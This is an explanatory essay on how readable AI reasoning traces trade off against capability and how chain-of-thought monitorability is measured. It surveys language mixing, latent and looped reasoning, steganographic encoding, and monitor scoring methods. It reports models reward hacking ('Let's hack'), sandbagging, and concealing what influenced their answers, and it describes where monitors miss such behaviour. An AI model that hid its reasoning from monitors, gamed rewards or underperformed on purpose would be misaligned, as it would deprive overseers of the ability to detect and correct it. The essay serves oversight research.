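# When to accept less readable AI reasoning in exchange for capability

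## What off-language and opaque reasoning are

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers or acts. Researchers call this writing the model's chain of thought (CoT), or its reasoning trace. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) credits the technique with most of the advances in AI reasoning over the past two years.

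People can also use the trace to oversee the model. A CoT monitor is an automated system, often a second language model, that reads the trace along with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case for closer review. Suspicious reasoning is often easy to spot. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) mentions traces with phrases as blunt as "Let's hack" in cases where a model exploited a flaw in its training rewards.

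A model's reasoning may not stay in a language its overseer knows, or in language at all. Off-language reasoning is a trace that departs from the expected human language into another language, a mixture of languages, or compressed private shorthand. Opaque reasoning is any reasoning that the available overseers cannot read. The two only partly overlap, and developers who confuse them will misjudge how much oversight they give up for a gain in speed or skill.

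### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which updates long lists of numbers called hidden states. The model uses the final hidden state to choose a token, adds that token to the text, and starts again at the first layer.

Information inside this process travels upwards. Suppose the top layer has worked out that a division leaves a remainder of 4. The bottom layer cannot get that result from the hidden states on the next pass, because a layer has access only to what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. But if the model writes "remainder 4", the result re-enters at the bottom, and the whole stack can use it for the next step. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues describe the trace as working memory. In the transformer, the architecture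 behind nearly all frontier systems, any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens. A model can complete a short series, such as an easy sum, by writing only the answer.

The tokens may carry information that a person cannot understand. Readability comes from pretraining, when the model picks up the ordinary meanings of words by learning to predict enormous amounts of human text. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure rewards the good attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

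*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually pure case of training a model without scoring the content of its reasoning. The experimental model, R1-Zero, was rewarded equally for giving a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between designated tags. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew much longer, were often hard to read, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

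Training of this kind reinforces whatever words lead to a rewarded answer, whether or not a person can easily read them. The trace is largely, but seldom entirely, unsupervised. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, and its safety reward model scored the reasoning together with the answer. Korbak and colleagues note that a reward on the final answer can also reshape the trace indirectly, since many of the same weights produce both.

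### Departures from readable language

The departures, ranked roughly from the least loss for an overseer to the most, are another human language, mixed languages, compressed or idiosyncratic text, encoded text, a bounded amount of recurrent depth, and fully latent reasoning.

Suppose a user asks in English how many trips a van needs to move 40 crates if it holds 12 at a time. A plain trace might read, "40 divided by 12 is 3, remainder 4. Three trips leave 4 crates, so the van needs a fourth." Here are three invented alternatives.

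- Another language: "40除以12等于3余4。三趟之后还剩4箱,所以需要第四趟。"
- Mixed languages: "40除以12等于3余4, so three trips leave 4 crates, 所以需要第四趟。"
- Compressed text: "40/12 3r4, spill, bump, 4 fin."

The Chinese and mixed versions both contain every step of the English one. Mixing is common in practice. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace about multiples of 60 that switches from English to Chinese halfway through and then back again. Across 15 input languages, there was little mixing when the question was in English or Chinese and more when it was in languages such as Arabic or Hindi. Mixing also increased with problem difficulty. The final answers mostly stayed in the user's language, so someone who sees only the answer would not know that the reasoning had switched languages.

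Compressed text is a worse problem, because no dictionary covers it. A reader can guess that "bump" means rounding up, but only because the sum is so easy. Several thousand words about an unfamiliar computer system would require many such guesses. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites a report on misbehaving agents in which OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original traces, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. Such interpretations help, but a reader who cannot follow the original has to trust that they are accurate.

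Encoded text still contains the reasoning, but in code. A simple code like Rot13, which shifts each letter by thirteen places, is harmless because any competent monitor can undo it. At the other extreme is steganography, which hides the message in the word choices or word order of text that reads normally. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy of the subject, counts both undecipherable traces and messages hidden inside legible text as encoded reasoning. Anyone can see that a trace is gibberish, but a good steganographic trace looks like a clean one, so it could easily do an overseer more harm than a modest amount of recurrent depth. The argument for still ranking steganography below recurrent depth is that the reasoning remains on record, and an investigator who later finds the key can read it.

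With recurrent depth, some of the reasoning never reaches the page. A model of this type, also called a looped transformer, sends its hidden states through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the arithmetic. If the model runs a stack of *L* layers *T* times, its effective depth is

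*L*<sub>eff</sub> = *L* × *T*

and if only some of the layers repeat, it is *L*<sub>fixed</sub> + *T* × *L*<sub>loop</sub>. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small open model from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. The number of stored weights stays the same.

Every transformer does some unwritten computing in each pass, and looping increases it. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives the example of replacing a 120-layer model with 60 layers run twice, which leaves the depth about the same. The early evidence on monitoring is mixed, which fits this. When Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang told Ouro models to conceal what had influenced their answers, extra loops made the traces less revealing on some tasks but not on others. They found no sign that looped models in general were less monitorable than ordinary models of matched size or depth.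 But the open looped models are small, and the result may not carry over to a frontier system such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which uses looping according to press reports.

Latent reasoning removes the limit. The model feeds its hidden state back in as the next input instead of a token, and it can repeat this any number of times. A token is a single choice from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a hidden state is a list of perhaps thousands of numbers with no agreed human meaning. People informally call the result neuralese, while the survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "implicit reasoning".

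If a 60-layer model takes 1,000 steps to work on a problem and writes every step down, its computation never runs for more than 60 layers without passing through text. If it goes through its layers twice per token, the limit is 120 layers. If all 1,000 steps are latent, it is 60,000. Redwood Research uses a more careful version of this count, called opaque serial depth, to tell the architectures apart.

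Latent reasoning can also occur alongside a visible trace. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a design that feeds back both the chosen token and the full hidden state that produced it. The model still produces text, though often less of it, but the hidden state is unreadable. An overseer could read the text but couldn't tell how much of the reasoning it left out. Davies and Bearman report in their latest edition, which covers developments through October 2026, that nobody has confirmed this kind of latent reasoning in a frontier model.

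### Who can read the trace

Whether a trace is opaque depends on the reader. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) grades traces from 0 to 4 on legibility, meaning whether the user can follow the text unaided, and from 0 to 4 on coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer needs. In one example, the question is in English and asks about the long side of a right triangle, and the trace is a complete solution in German. The trace scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

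Good German gets the same zero as random letters. Emmons and colleagues chose this strict rule because they assume that the person who asked the question is the first to check the trace, and because they think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language as an anomaly. They concede that the rule may fail on translation tasks, and that a later version could accept any widely used language.

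The rule is too strict for a company whose monitor is a multilingual language model. The monitor can read or translate the Chinese trace about the van and raise the same alarm it would for an English one. An English-speaking reviewer who wants to check the alarm needs the translation, which takes time and may contain errors, but these drawbacks are small compared with losing the reasoning itself. Compressed shorthand can easily be a more serious departure from readable English than Chinese is, even though most of its words are English.

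### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Discussions of readable reasoning tend to conflate three properties. The first is legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that earlier work defines the term inconsistently, and that a reasoning trace can be coherent line by line yet skip steps that only a strong model could fill in.

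A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model may reach an answer first and then write a plausible argument for it, which makes the trace legible but unfaithful. Emmons and colleagues point out that faithfulness can't be measured directly, because nobody can yet read the internal computation well enough to compare it with the text.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify a property of a model's behaviour, such as an intent to do harm or an error, from what the monitor can observe. It depends on both the model and the monitor, so a better monitor can raise it without any change to the model.

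Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish the three with an experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They had open models look for security flaws in computer code. One model wrote that null characters inside a piece of text would cause a program to set aside too little memory, letting an attacker overflow it. The explanation was readable but wrong. A null character marks the end of a string, and the functions that measure the text stop at the same one as those that copy it, so the copies fit.

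Two human reviewers rejected the analysis, but a jury of three OpenAI models accepted it unanimously, even though the jury had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A human expert who saw the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, which suggests that the jury had enough information but failed to use it.

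The traces probably reflected reasoning the model used. When Li and colleagues suppressed an internal signal associated with the step "identifies a vulnerability", the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed randomly chosen signals. They treat this as evidence about faithfulness, not proof of it, and the result covers the whole set of tasks, not just the null-character case. Still, even though a person could read the traces and there was some evidence that they were faithful, a well-equipped monitor could not reliably tell the good ones from the bad.

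Their other experiment had the opposite result. The models answered factual questions with and without a hint from a supposed authority, and a monitor correctly identified the answers that the hint had changed. But a simple rule that used only the final answers did just as well, so the monitor's success is no evidence that the traces were useful. Seven analyses of the models' internals also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the traces' faithfulness remained unverified.

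### Where the trade is made

Developers and their customers can give up readable reasoning at three points, and they know different things at each.

A developer chooses the architecture and the training before the model exists. Redwood Research notes that opaque serial depth can be calculated from the design at this stage, before paying for a training run. The developer also chooses the rewards, such as DeepSeek's bonus for keeping to one language, and makes further decisions during training. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer whose model is becoming less monitorable might go back to an earlier saved version. They also say that a small loss of monitorability could be worth it if direct supervision of the reasoning made a model much better aligned.

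The developer then decides whether and how to release the model. It can now test the finished model's traces, but it has already paid for the training and may have rivals close behind. It can release the model widely, restrict who may use it, add other safeguards or hold it back. OpenAI faced this decision with GPT-6 Astra, which it released while reporting a substantial decrease in monitorability.

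Last, a deployer, meaning a business or public body that puts the model to work, chooses which model to use and sometimes how to run it. The Ouro models can run with four, six or eight loops on the same weights, so whoever operates them decides how much hidden computing they do. Most choices give the deployer less control than that, and it often makes them knowing little about the model. Li and colleagues distinguish access to a model's internals, to the raw trace, to a summary from the provider, and to an explanation written for users. A summary may leave out the hesitations and changes of course that a monitor would want to see. Providers may withhold the raw trace because competitors could train on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer omits. A deployer can therefore pick a model for its readable reasoning, never see that reasoning, and depend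 on the provider to monitor it.

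## What models gain by departing from readable language

A developer who insists on a readable trace may have to give up some accuracy, speed or money. The amount depends on which departure from readable language they rule out. Researchers have measured the effect of changing languages many times, though mostly on open models well below the frontier. There is no comparable public evidence for latent reasoning in a frontier model.

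### DeepSeek's language reward

DeepSeek gave R1 a language-consistency reward to curb the mixing that had appeared in R1-Zero's traces. *DeepSeek-R1* defines it as

*language reward* = words of the trace in the target language ÷ all words of the trace

DeepSeek scored each reasoning trace by the share of its words in the target language, so if the target was English, a trace with 900 English words out of 1,000 earned 0.9. It added this score directly to the rest of the reward. DeepSeek said it did this because people prefer reasoning they can read.

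How hard such a reward pushes depends on the training method. For each question the model makes sixteen attempts, and the algorithm gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

*advantage* = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In an invented group of only four attempts, a correct answer is worth 1 and the language rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. If all four attempts are correct, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training discourages a trace with a tenth of its words in the wrong language about as strongly as it would normally discourage a wrong answer. If only one attempt at each language reward level is correct, the correct attempts get advantages of about 1.09 and 0.90, the wrong ones get about −0.90 and −1.09, and language hardly matters.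 The language reward has most of its effect on questions where the attempts all succeed or all fail, which may be part of why it reduces accuracy so little.

DeepSeek tested the effect of the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, a smaller model that learned from R1's outputs. The reward stopped the model's traces from drifting further from a single language as training went on. With the reward, the model did about as well on a maths benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek plotted these results without stating figures. Later papers often cite the experiment as proof that enforcing one language made R1 itself less accurate, but a small loss on one benchmark in a much smaller model is not enough to support that claim.

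The journal version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives scores for R1-Zero, R1 and the versions in between. These appear to show a larger loss in capability from making the reasoning more readable. On problems from China's national high school mathematics olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and the more readable R1 scored 78.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero scored 75.8% and R1 scored 71.5%.

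The intermediate versions suggest a different cause. DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, and its olympiad score fell to 58.0%. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall in reasoning performance to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning with the language reward then raised the score to 73.9%. The score might have recovered further without the language reward, but nobody can tell from these figures. R1 also beat R1-Zero on the AIME, 79.8% to 77.9%, and in programming contests, with a Codeforces rating of 2,029 against 1,444.

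### Stopping a model from switching

A more direct test is to prevent a finished model from switching languages. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, did this with QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. They gave it MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, in Chinese and in English. It switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to the Chinese versions, about seven times per problem on average, but in 0.6% of its answers to the English versions.

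They then blocked English tokens while the model worked on the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points, even though only about 4% of the tokens had been in English. One of their examples suggests why a few words might matter. "Undefined" is a single token with an exact mathematical meaning, while the two usual Chinese translations take two tokens each and can also mean "meaningless" or "not yet defined".

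Other switches look more like habit. The model would switch to English to write "wait a minute" or "Final Answer", phrases it may have picked up from its training examples. Blocking these switches could hurt performance simply because the model is used to making them, even if Chinese would have worked just as well. The experiment measures how much forbidding English hurts a model that had learned to use it, and a model trained from the start to reason in Chinese might lose less.

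The effect reversed on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, where the model did better when confined to Chinese. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that the model had seen most problems of this kind in Chinese, so switching to English hurt its performance. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help or harm. Using it to steer the model raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points over letting the model switch freely.

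Wang, Lange and colleagues controlled the script of the reasoning trace instead of its language, which is easier because tokens in different scripts don't overlap. They tested three distilled R1 models, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. For questions in English, French or Chinese, restricting the trace to the language's own script worked about as well as leaving it unrestricted. For questions in Hindi, forcing the trace into Latin script improved accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese questions also improved with Latin or Chinese script, and was lowest when the trace was in the question's own script.

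The benefit seems to come from reasoning in a language the model knows well, usually English or Chinese for these models, rather than from mixing languages. A model allowed to use both Latin and Chinese script did not beat one confined to either.

This is good for oversight, because a company whose reviewers read English could require English traces, and doing so would probably have raised the scores on the Hindi puzzles. However, Hindi speakers who want to check the reasoning would then need a translation.

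English, the language that gives the best answers, may give a somewhat weaker record of how the model reached them. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut reasoning traces short or inserted errors into them, then checked whether the answers changed. Models depended on their traces less in English than in other languages, and larger models depended on them less than smaller ones did.

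### Why training favours switching

Models can start mixing languages in their reasoning without anyone asking them to. Li, Xin and colleagues examined successive checkpoints of a small model during reinforcement learning and found that mixing increased as training went on. Mixed-language attempts did better than single-language attempts at the same problem, so they earned higher advantages and the algorithm reinforced them. Supervised training on human-chosen answers reduced mixing, since people mostly write and reward text in one language.

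Their measurements also complicate DeepSeek's account. On the Chinese MATH500 problems, R1-Zero switched languages in 10.9% of its answers and R1 in 27.1%, even though only R1 was trained with the language reward. Neither switched on the English problems. Li, Xin and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from their test procedure, which always took the most probable next token. How often a model mixes languages can depend on settings unrelated to its training.

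The 70-billion-parameter model also mixed languages more on harder problems. Wang, Lange and colleagues measured mixing by entropy, which is zero when every line of a trace is in the same language. Entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary maths to 0.32 on high school maths and 0.39 on college maths. If harder problems lead to more mixing, a test on easy questions will understate how unreadable a model's traces become in serious use.

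Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, found that the change can be abrupt. They told models to reason in the language of the question and gave them maths problems at four levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, the distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model kept to Swahili in 89.9% of its traces and answered 4.5% of the problems correctly. One level up, it kept to Swahili in only 1.9% of its traces and answered 35.7% correctly. The pattern was the same in Telugu, where accuracy rose from 22.9% to 41.9% as the model kept to the language less often.

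Scores should fall when problems get harder, so a change of language is a plausible explanation for these rises. But the two levels contain different problems, and Shafique and Marchisio did not vary the language on the same problems, so the size of the benefit remains a guess.

Harder problems made these models switch out of languages they knew badly, but when another small model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, worked on the English problems, its traces stayed almost entirely in English. This held even as its accuracy fell from 94.0% at the lowest difficulty level to 14.0% at the highest.

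### The cost depends on how the developer enforces the language

Asking a model to reason in a particular language often fails. When Zhao and colleagues told open models to think in the language of the question, many still reasoned in English, especially if the question was in a language with little training data. Writing the first sentence of the trace for the model, in the desired language, worked much better. This method raised the share of Yoruba in Qwen3-14B's traces from 7% to 91%, but the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions in Yoruba fell from 42% to 20%. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that controlling the language of the trace reduced accuracy.

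The average effect differed greatly between models. Across the fifteen languages that Zhao and colleagues tested, the forced opening lowered Qwen3-14B's mean accuracy from about 69% to 58%. Of the three largest models, the two with 32 billion parameters changed by less than 1.5 points, one up and one down, and the distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from about 69% to 71%. Eight models are too few to establish a trend with size, and compliance also varied. Still, a small model's result is a poor guide to how much accuracy a large one would lose.

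All of these methods push a finished model into a language it would not have used. Training can make the change less harmful. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this with two small Qwen3 models in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*. They first translated 30% of the lines in a set of English traces and trained the model on the mixed result. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer received a reward of 1, or 1.1 if enough of the trace was in the target language. The required share rose in stages from 10% of the steps to 95%. A wrong answer received at most 0.1, so a model could never increase its reward by giving up correctness for language.

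They compared this with two alternatives. One rewarded only correct answers, and the model reasoned almost entirely in English. The other also gave a plain bonus, from the start, for responses in the target language. Accuracy on two sets of maths problems, averaged over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, was as follows.

| Model and benchmark | Language left free | Plain language bonus | Gradual switching |
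|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMATH | 32.9% | 26.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMATH | 40.0% | 31.8% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-ProX maths | 75.8% | 69.0% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-ProX maths | 81.2% | 77.2% | 79.0% |

The plain bonus lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Gradual switching lowered it by about 2 points at most, and in one case not at all, while putting well over 90% of the reasoning steps in the user's language. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the gradual method also started from different training examples. But when Wang, Liu and colleagues dropped the rising threshold and immediately rewarded every increase in the target language, accuracy was lower throughout training. Much of the apparent loss from requiring a readable language therefore comes from imposing the requirement clumsily.

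A language reward can also produce traces that pass the language check but are hard to read. M-Thinker, another method in the comparison, combines a language check on the whole response with a reward from a stronger model for reasoning that matches good English reasoning. When Wang, Liu and colleagues reproduced it, they got traces full of English and Chinese words, with just enough of the target language to pass the check. One Thai trace included long runs of broken mathematical notation.

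Neither M-Thinker's accuracy, which was high, nor its pass rate on the check would have revealed the problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues revealed it with a stricter measure, the share of responses that were both correct and mostly in the target language. When they raised the threshold for "mostly" from 80% of the steps to 95%, M-Thinker's share fell from 38.2% to 22.9%, while the share for gradual switching fell only from 37.9% to 34.3%. A developer who reports that a model keeps to English 98% of the time should also have people read some of the traces.

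### What hidden computation could save

One argument for latent reasoning is that a hidden state can carry far more information than a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, since 2<sup>17</sup> is roughly 131,000. A hidden state made of 4,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold up to 64,000 bits. Most of that capacity may be useless for reasoning, but a model that feeds the hidden state back in doesn't have to express its intermediate results one token at a time. It could, for instance, develop several partial solutions at once, while a written trace has to work through them one by one.

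Latent reasoning saves computation only if it uses fewer steps than written reasoning uses tokens. Each latent step runs the hidden state through the same layers used to generate a token, and takes about as much computation. If 300 latent steps can replace 1,000 tokens, the model saves about 70% of the computation for that stretch of reasoning. If it needs as many latent steps as tokens, any benefit has to come from better answers.

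Recurrent depth has a different balance of costs. A model that runs its layers *T* times per token does about *T* times the work for each token, so the cost of a trace with *n* tokens grows with

*T* × *n*

Ouro-2.6B-Thinking runs its layers four times per token, so it would have to finish in under a quarter of the tokens to use less computation than a model that runs the same layers once. Compared with a conventional 192-layer model, which has the same effective depth, it does similar work per token but stores only a quarter as many layers. The memory saving is certain, but any saving in computation depends on shorter reasoning traces, which give an overseer less to read.

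The designs make these savings possible, but how much of them a model achieves has to be tested by experiment. The latent-reasoning designs from 2024 and 2025 that Korbak and colleagues cite are, like the Ouro models, research systems much smaller than a frontier model. Even if the press is right that GPT-6 Astra uses looping, its scores don't settle the question either, because they also reflect its data, its size and the rest of its training.

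Developers face pressure to pursue the saving even though its size is uncertain. Delaney, Guest and Araujo warn in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reasoning outside human language might perform comparably at lower cost. A company that refused to switch could then lose business to one that did, even if both would prefer that nobody switched. Delaney and colleagues call the cost to a developer of staying monitorable, set against the benefit to society, the "monitorability tax". They argue that its size should determine how much coordination is needed, from voluntary agreements between companies to international ones.

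### Paying for readability with a longer trace

A developer may be able to make a model easier to monitor by using more computation instead of accepting lower accuracy. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a smaller model with a longer trace can sometimes match a larger one with a shorter trace while being easier to monitor, though the smaller model needs more computation in total.

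The computation needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion needs 15,000 tokens to do as well. The smaller model uses a fifth of the computation per token but generates 7.5 times as many tokens, so it uses 50% more computation in total. If it needed only 10,000 tokens, the two would use the same amount.

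A bank that wants to check each of a few hundred decisions a day could probably afford 50% more computation easily. The same increase might be prohibitively expensive for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and the longer wait would annoy them even if the company could afford it. The option may also be unavailable on the hardest problems, if no amount of reasoning lets a smaller model match the largest one.

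Before giving up a readable trace, a developer should therefore have to show more than better performance than a readable model that uses the same amount of computation. The developer should also say how much computation a readable model would need to reach the same performance, and whether it could reach it at all.

### Which gains are worth weighing

By this test, the large gains in the language experiments don't justify opaque reasoning. They come from letting a model switch from Hindi, Swahili or Yoruba to a language it knows better, usually English or Chinese, which most developers' monitors can read. When a model already knows the languages well, letting it switch between them has had effects ranging from a small loss to a gain of about 6 points, and a better-trained model might achieve much of that gain while reasoning in a single language. These results come from models with at most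 70 billion parameters, tested mostly on maths and logic puzzles with answers that a program can check, so they are weak evidence about an agent that works on a company's computer systems for a day.

The experiments also leave out compressed private shorthand, which could make a trace considerably shorter but which no translator can reliably turn back into readable language. Its benefits at frontier scale are as poorly documented as those of latent reasoning. Using either would certainly cause a large loss of oversight, in return for a gain that outsiders cannot yet check.

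## How loss of monitorability is measured

To weigh lost oversight against better performance, a developer needs to measure the loss. Researchers have proposed five ways to do this: grading the text of a model's reasoning traces, testing how well a monitor can predict the model's behaviour from them, checking whether the model can reshape its trace on request, testing what it can do without writing one, and calculating from its design how much it can compute between readable steps. None of these directly measures what an overseer would miss, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

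### Grading the text

The easiest measure to run uses a language model to grade reasoning traces for legibility and coverage, the two scores that Emmons and colleagues devised. A developer needs a set of questions, the traces and answers of the model being tested, and a grading prompt that any capable model can apply. The grader marks each trace out of 4 for legibility and out of 4 for coverage, and the developer averages each mark over the set and reports it as a percentage.

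Emmons and colleagues count a trace only if the task was hard and the answer was right. On an easy task, the trace could be a justification made up after the model reached its answer. On a hard task that the model fails, the trace may be muddled because the task was beyond the model's ability, so the score would partly measure ability. A correct answer to a hard question implies that the necessary reasoning happened somewhere, and the scores are meant to show whether it happened in the trace. They do not mark a trace down for length or wrong turns.

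To check their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, they deliberately damaged good traces. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut legibility from nearly 100% to between 0 and 50%. Deleting reasoning steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high, as it should. They then graded five models on difficult science, maths and puzzle benchmarks. Legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%, with Qwen3 235B lowest on both. No trace scored below 2 for legibility. Most lapses were in coverage. For example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B sometimes gave a final answer that nothing in its trace supported.

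Scores this close to the ceiling are of little use for judging which model is easier to oversee, though a later fall would be noticeable. Emmons and colleagues offer them as an early warning and recommend separate stress tests for models that may be trying to mislead a reader. They also acknowledge that the scores could overestimate monitorability in practice, because nobody knows all the ways traces go wrong outside benchmarks. There is no answer key for a day of an agent's work on a company's computer systems, so the rule of grading only correct answers is hard to apply to the work an overseer worries about most.

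The grader must also distinguish a derivation from something that only looks like one. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with artificial school maths problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. To count a manatee's organs, the model should add its salivary glands to its other organs. A trace that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands gets the same total, since both are 21, and its arithmetic is correct, but the step makes no sense.

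Researchers trained a small model (124 million parameters) on valid reasoning traces for problems of up to 15 operations. On problems in that range, correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. The model answered 58.0% of problems with 23 operations correctly, and 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems came with invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

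A model can benefit from training on invalid traces. When Puduppully and colleagues lightly scrambled the training traces, the resulting model never wrote a valid trace, yet it answered 60.1% of the 23-operation problems correctly, slightly more than the model trained on clean traces. Another model, trained on problems paired with traces from other problems, still answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly, though most of these were short. On 15-operation problems it answered only about 20% correctly, not far above the 15% or so it would have scored by always answering zero.

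These models are tiny and were trained on only one kind of puzzle. Puduppully and colleagues also caution that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning, and they did not test whether the traces were faithful. But the gap between correct answers and valid traces widened as the problems moved beyond the training range, even though the models had been given no incentive to hide anything. A developer who grades traces on familiar benchmarks may therefore get a better result than a customer would on unfamiliar work.

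### Scoring a monitor's predictions

A more direct approach is to give traces to a monitor and count how often it is right. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper that found smaller models with longer traces easier to monitor, set out a way to do this. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released most of the datasets and the scoring code. The monitor reads a trace and says whether the model's behaviour had some property, such as cheating on a task. Its score is

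*g-mean*² = *TPR* × *TNR*

The true positive rate (*TPR*), or recall, is the share of cases the monitor flags among those that have the property. The true negative rate (*TNR*) is the share it does not flag among those that lack the property.

Multiplying the true positive rate by the true negative rate prevents a monitor from scoring well without distinguishing cheating from other cases. If only 1% of cases involve cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its *g-mean*² is zero. A monitor that flags everything also scores zero, and one that flags cases at random with probability *q* scores *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 0.25.

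The formula gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, which few overseers would. Suppose one monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and correctly passes 90% of harmless ones, while another catches 90% and correctly passes 95%. Both score 0.855. If an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, the first monitor misses 5 harmful actions and raises about 100,000 false alarms, while the second misses 10 and raises about 50,000. A company would choose between them based on how much harm a missed action could do and how many alarms its staff could check, neither of which is included in the combined score.

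OpenAI's suite contains three kinds of tests. In an intervention test, the evaluator adds something to the prompt, such as a hint that favours one answer, and the monitor has to tell from the trace whether the addition influenced the model. A process test uses a problem with only a few known routes to the solution, and the monitor looks for one of them. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to spot something the evaluator can verify from the result, such as a program that passes tests it could not have passed legitimately.

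Outcome-property tests come closest to real misbehaviour, but they depend on correct labels. If a coding task labelled impossible has an honest solution, a monitor that correctly finds nothing wrong may be marked as mistaken. Intervention tests are easier to produce in large numbers, since an evaluator can add a hint to almost any question. But a model that openly admits to following a hint may be less open about a plan to do harm.

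Intervention tests also need some statistical care. The evaluator runs the model many times without the hint and many times with it, and calculates the total effect,

*TE* = *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the share of attempts that give the hinted answer when the hint is present and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share when it is absent. Suppose that the hint raises the share from 20% to 80%. With 30 attempts of each kind, the hinted answer appears 6 times without the hint and 24 times with it. The model would have given some of those 24 answers anyway, and nobody can tell which. But the ratio *TE*/*p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.75, so the evaluator can attribute at least 18 of them to the hint, and a monitor that detects the hint's influence in 18 or more gets full marks for recall.

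Even if the hint has no effect, random variation will make the total effect look positive on about half the problems. Guan and colleagues originally kept every problem with a positive effect, which penalised their monitor for missing influences that did not exist. They now use 60% of the 30 attempts of each kind to decide whether the effect is large enough to be credible, meaning more than 1.96 times its standard error, and the remaining 40% to calculate the score. Using the same attempts for both would favour problems where chance had exaggerated the effect.

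The change removed an apparent loss of monitorability. The score on one test, for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), had seemed to fall late in the reinforcement learning of a frontier model. Under the new method, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, too few to report. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so there was little for the monitor to detect.

A gap in the results can mean that a model no longer responds to the test, and the developer can't tell from the gap whether the monitor would catch the model if it did respond. Comparing models is also harder because a hint that sways one may not sway another, so two models' scores on the same benchmark can be based on largely different problems.

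OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found most frontier models fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. Monitors that could read the reasoning trace did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not materially lower monitorability scores.

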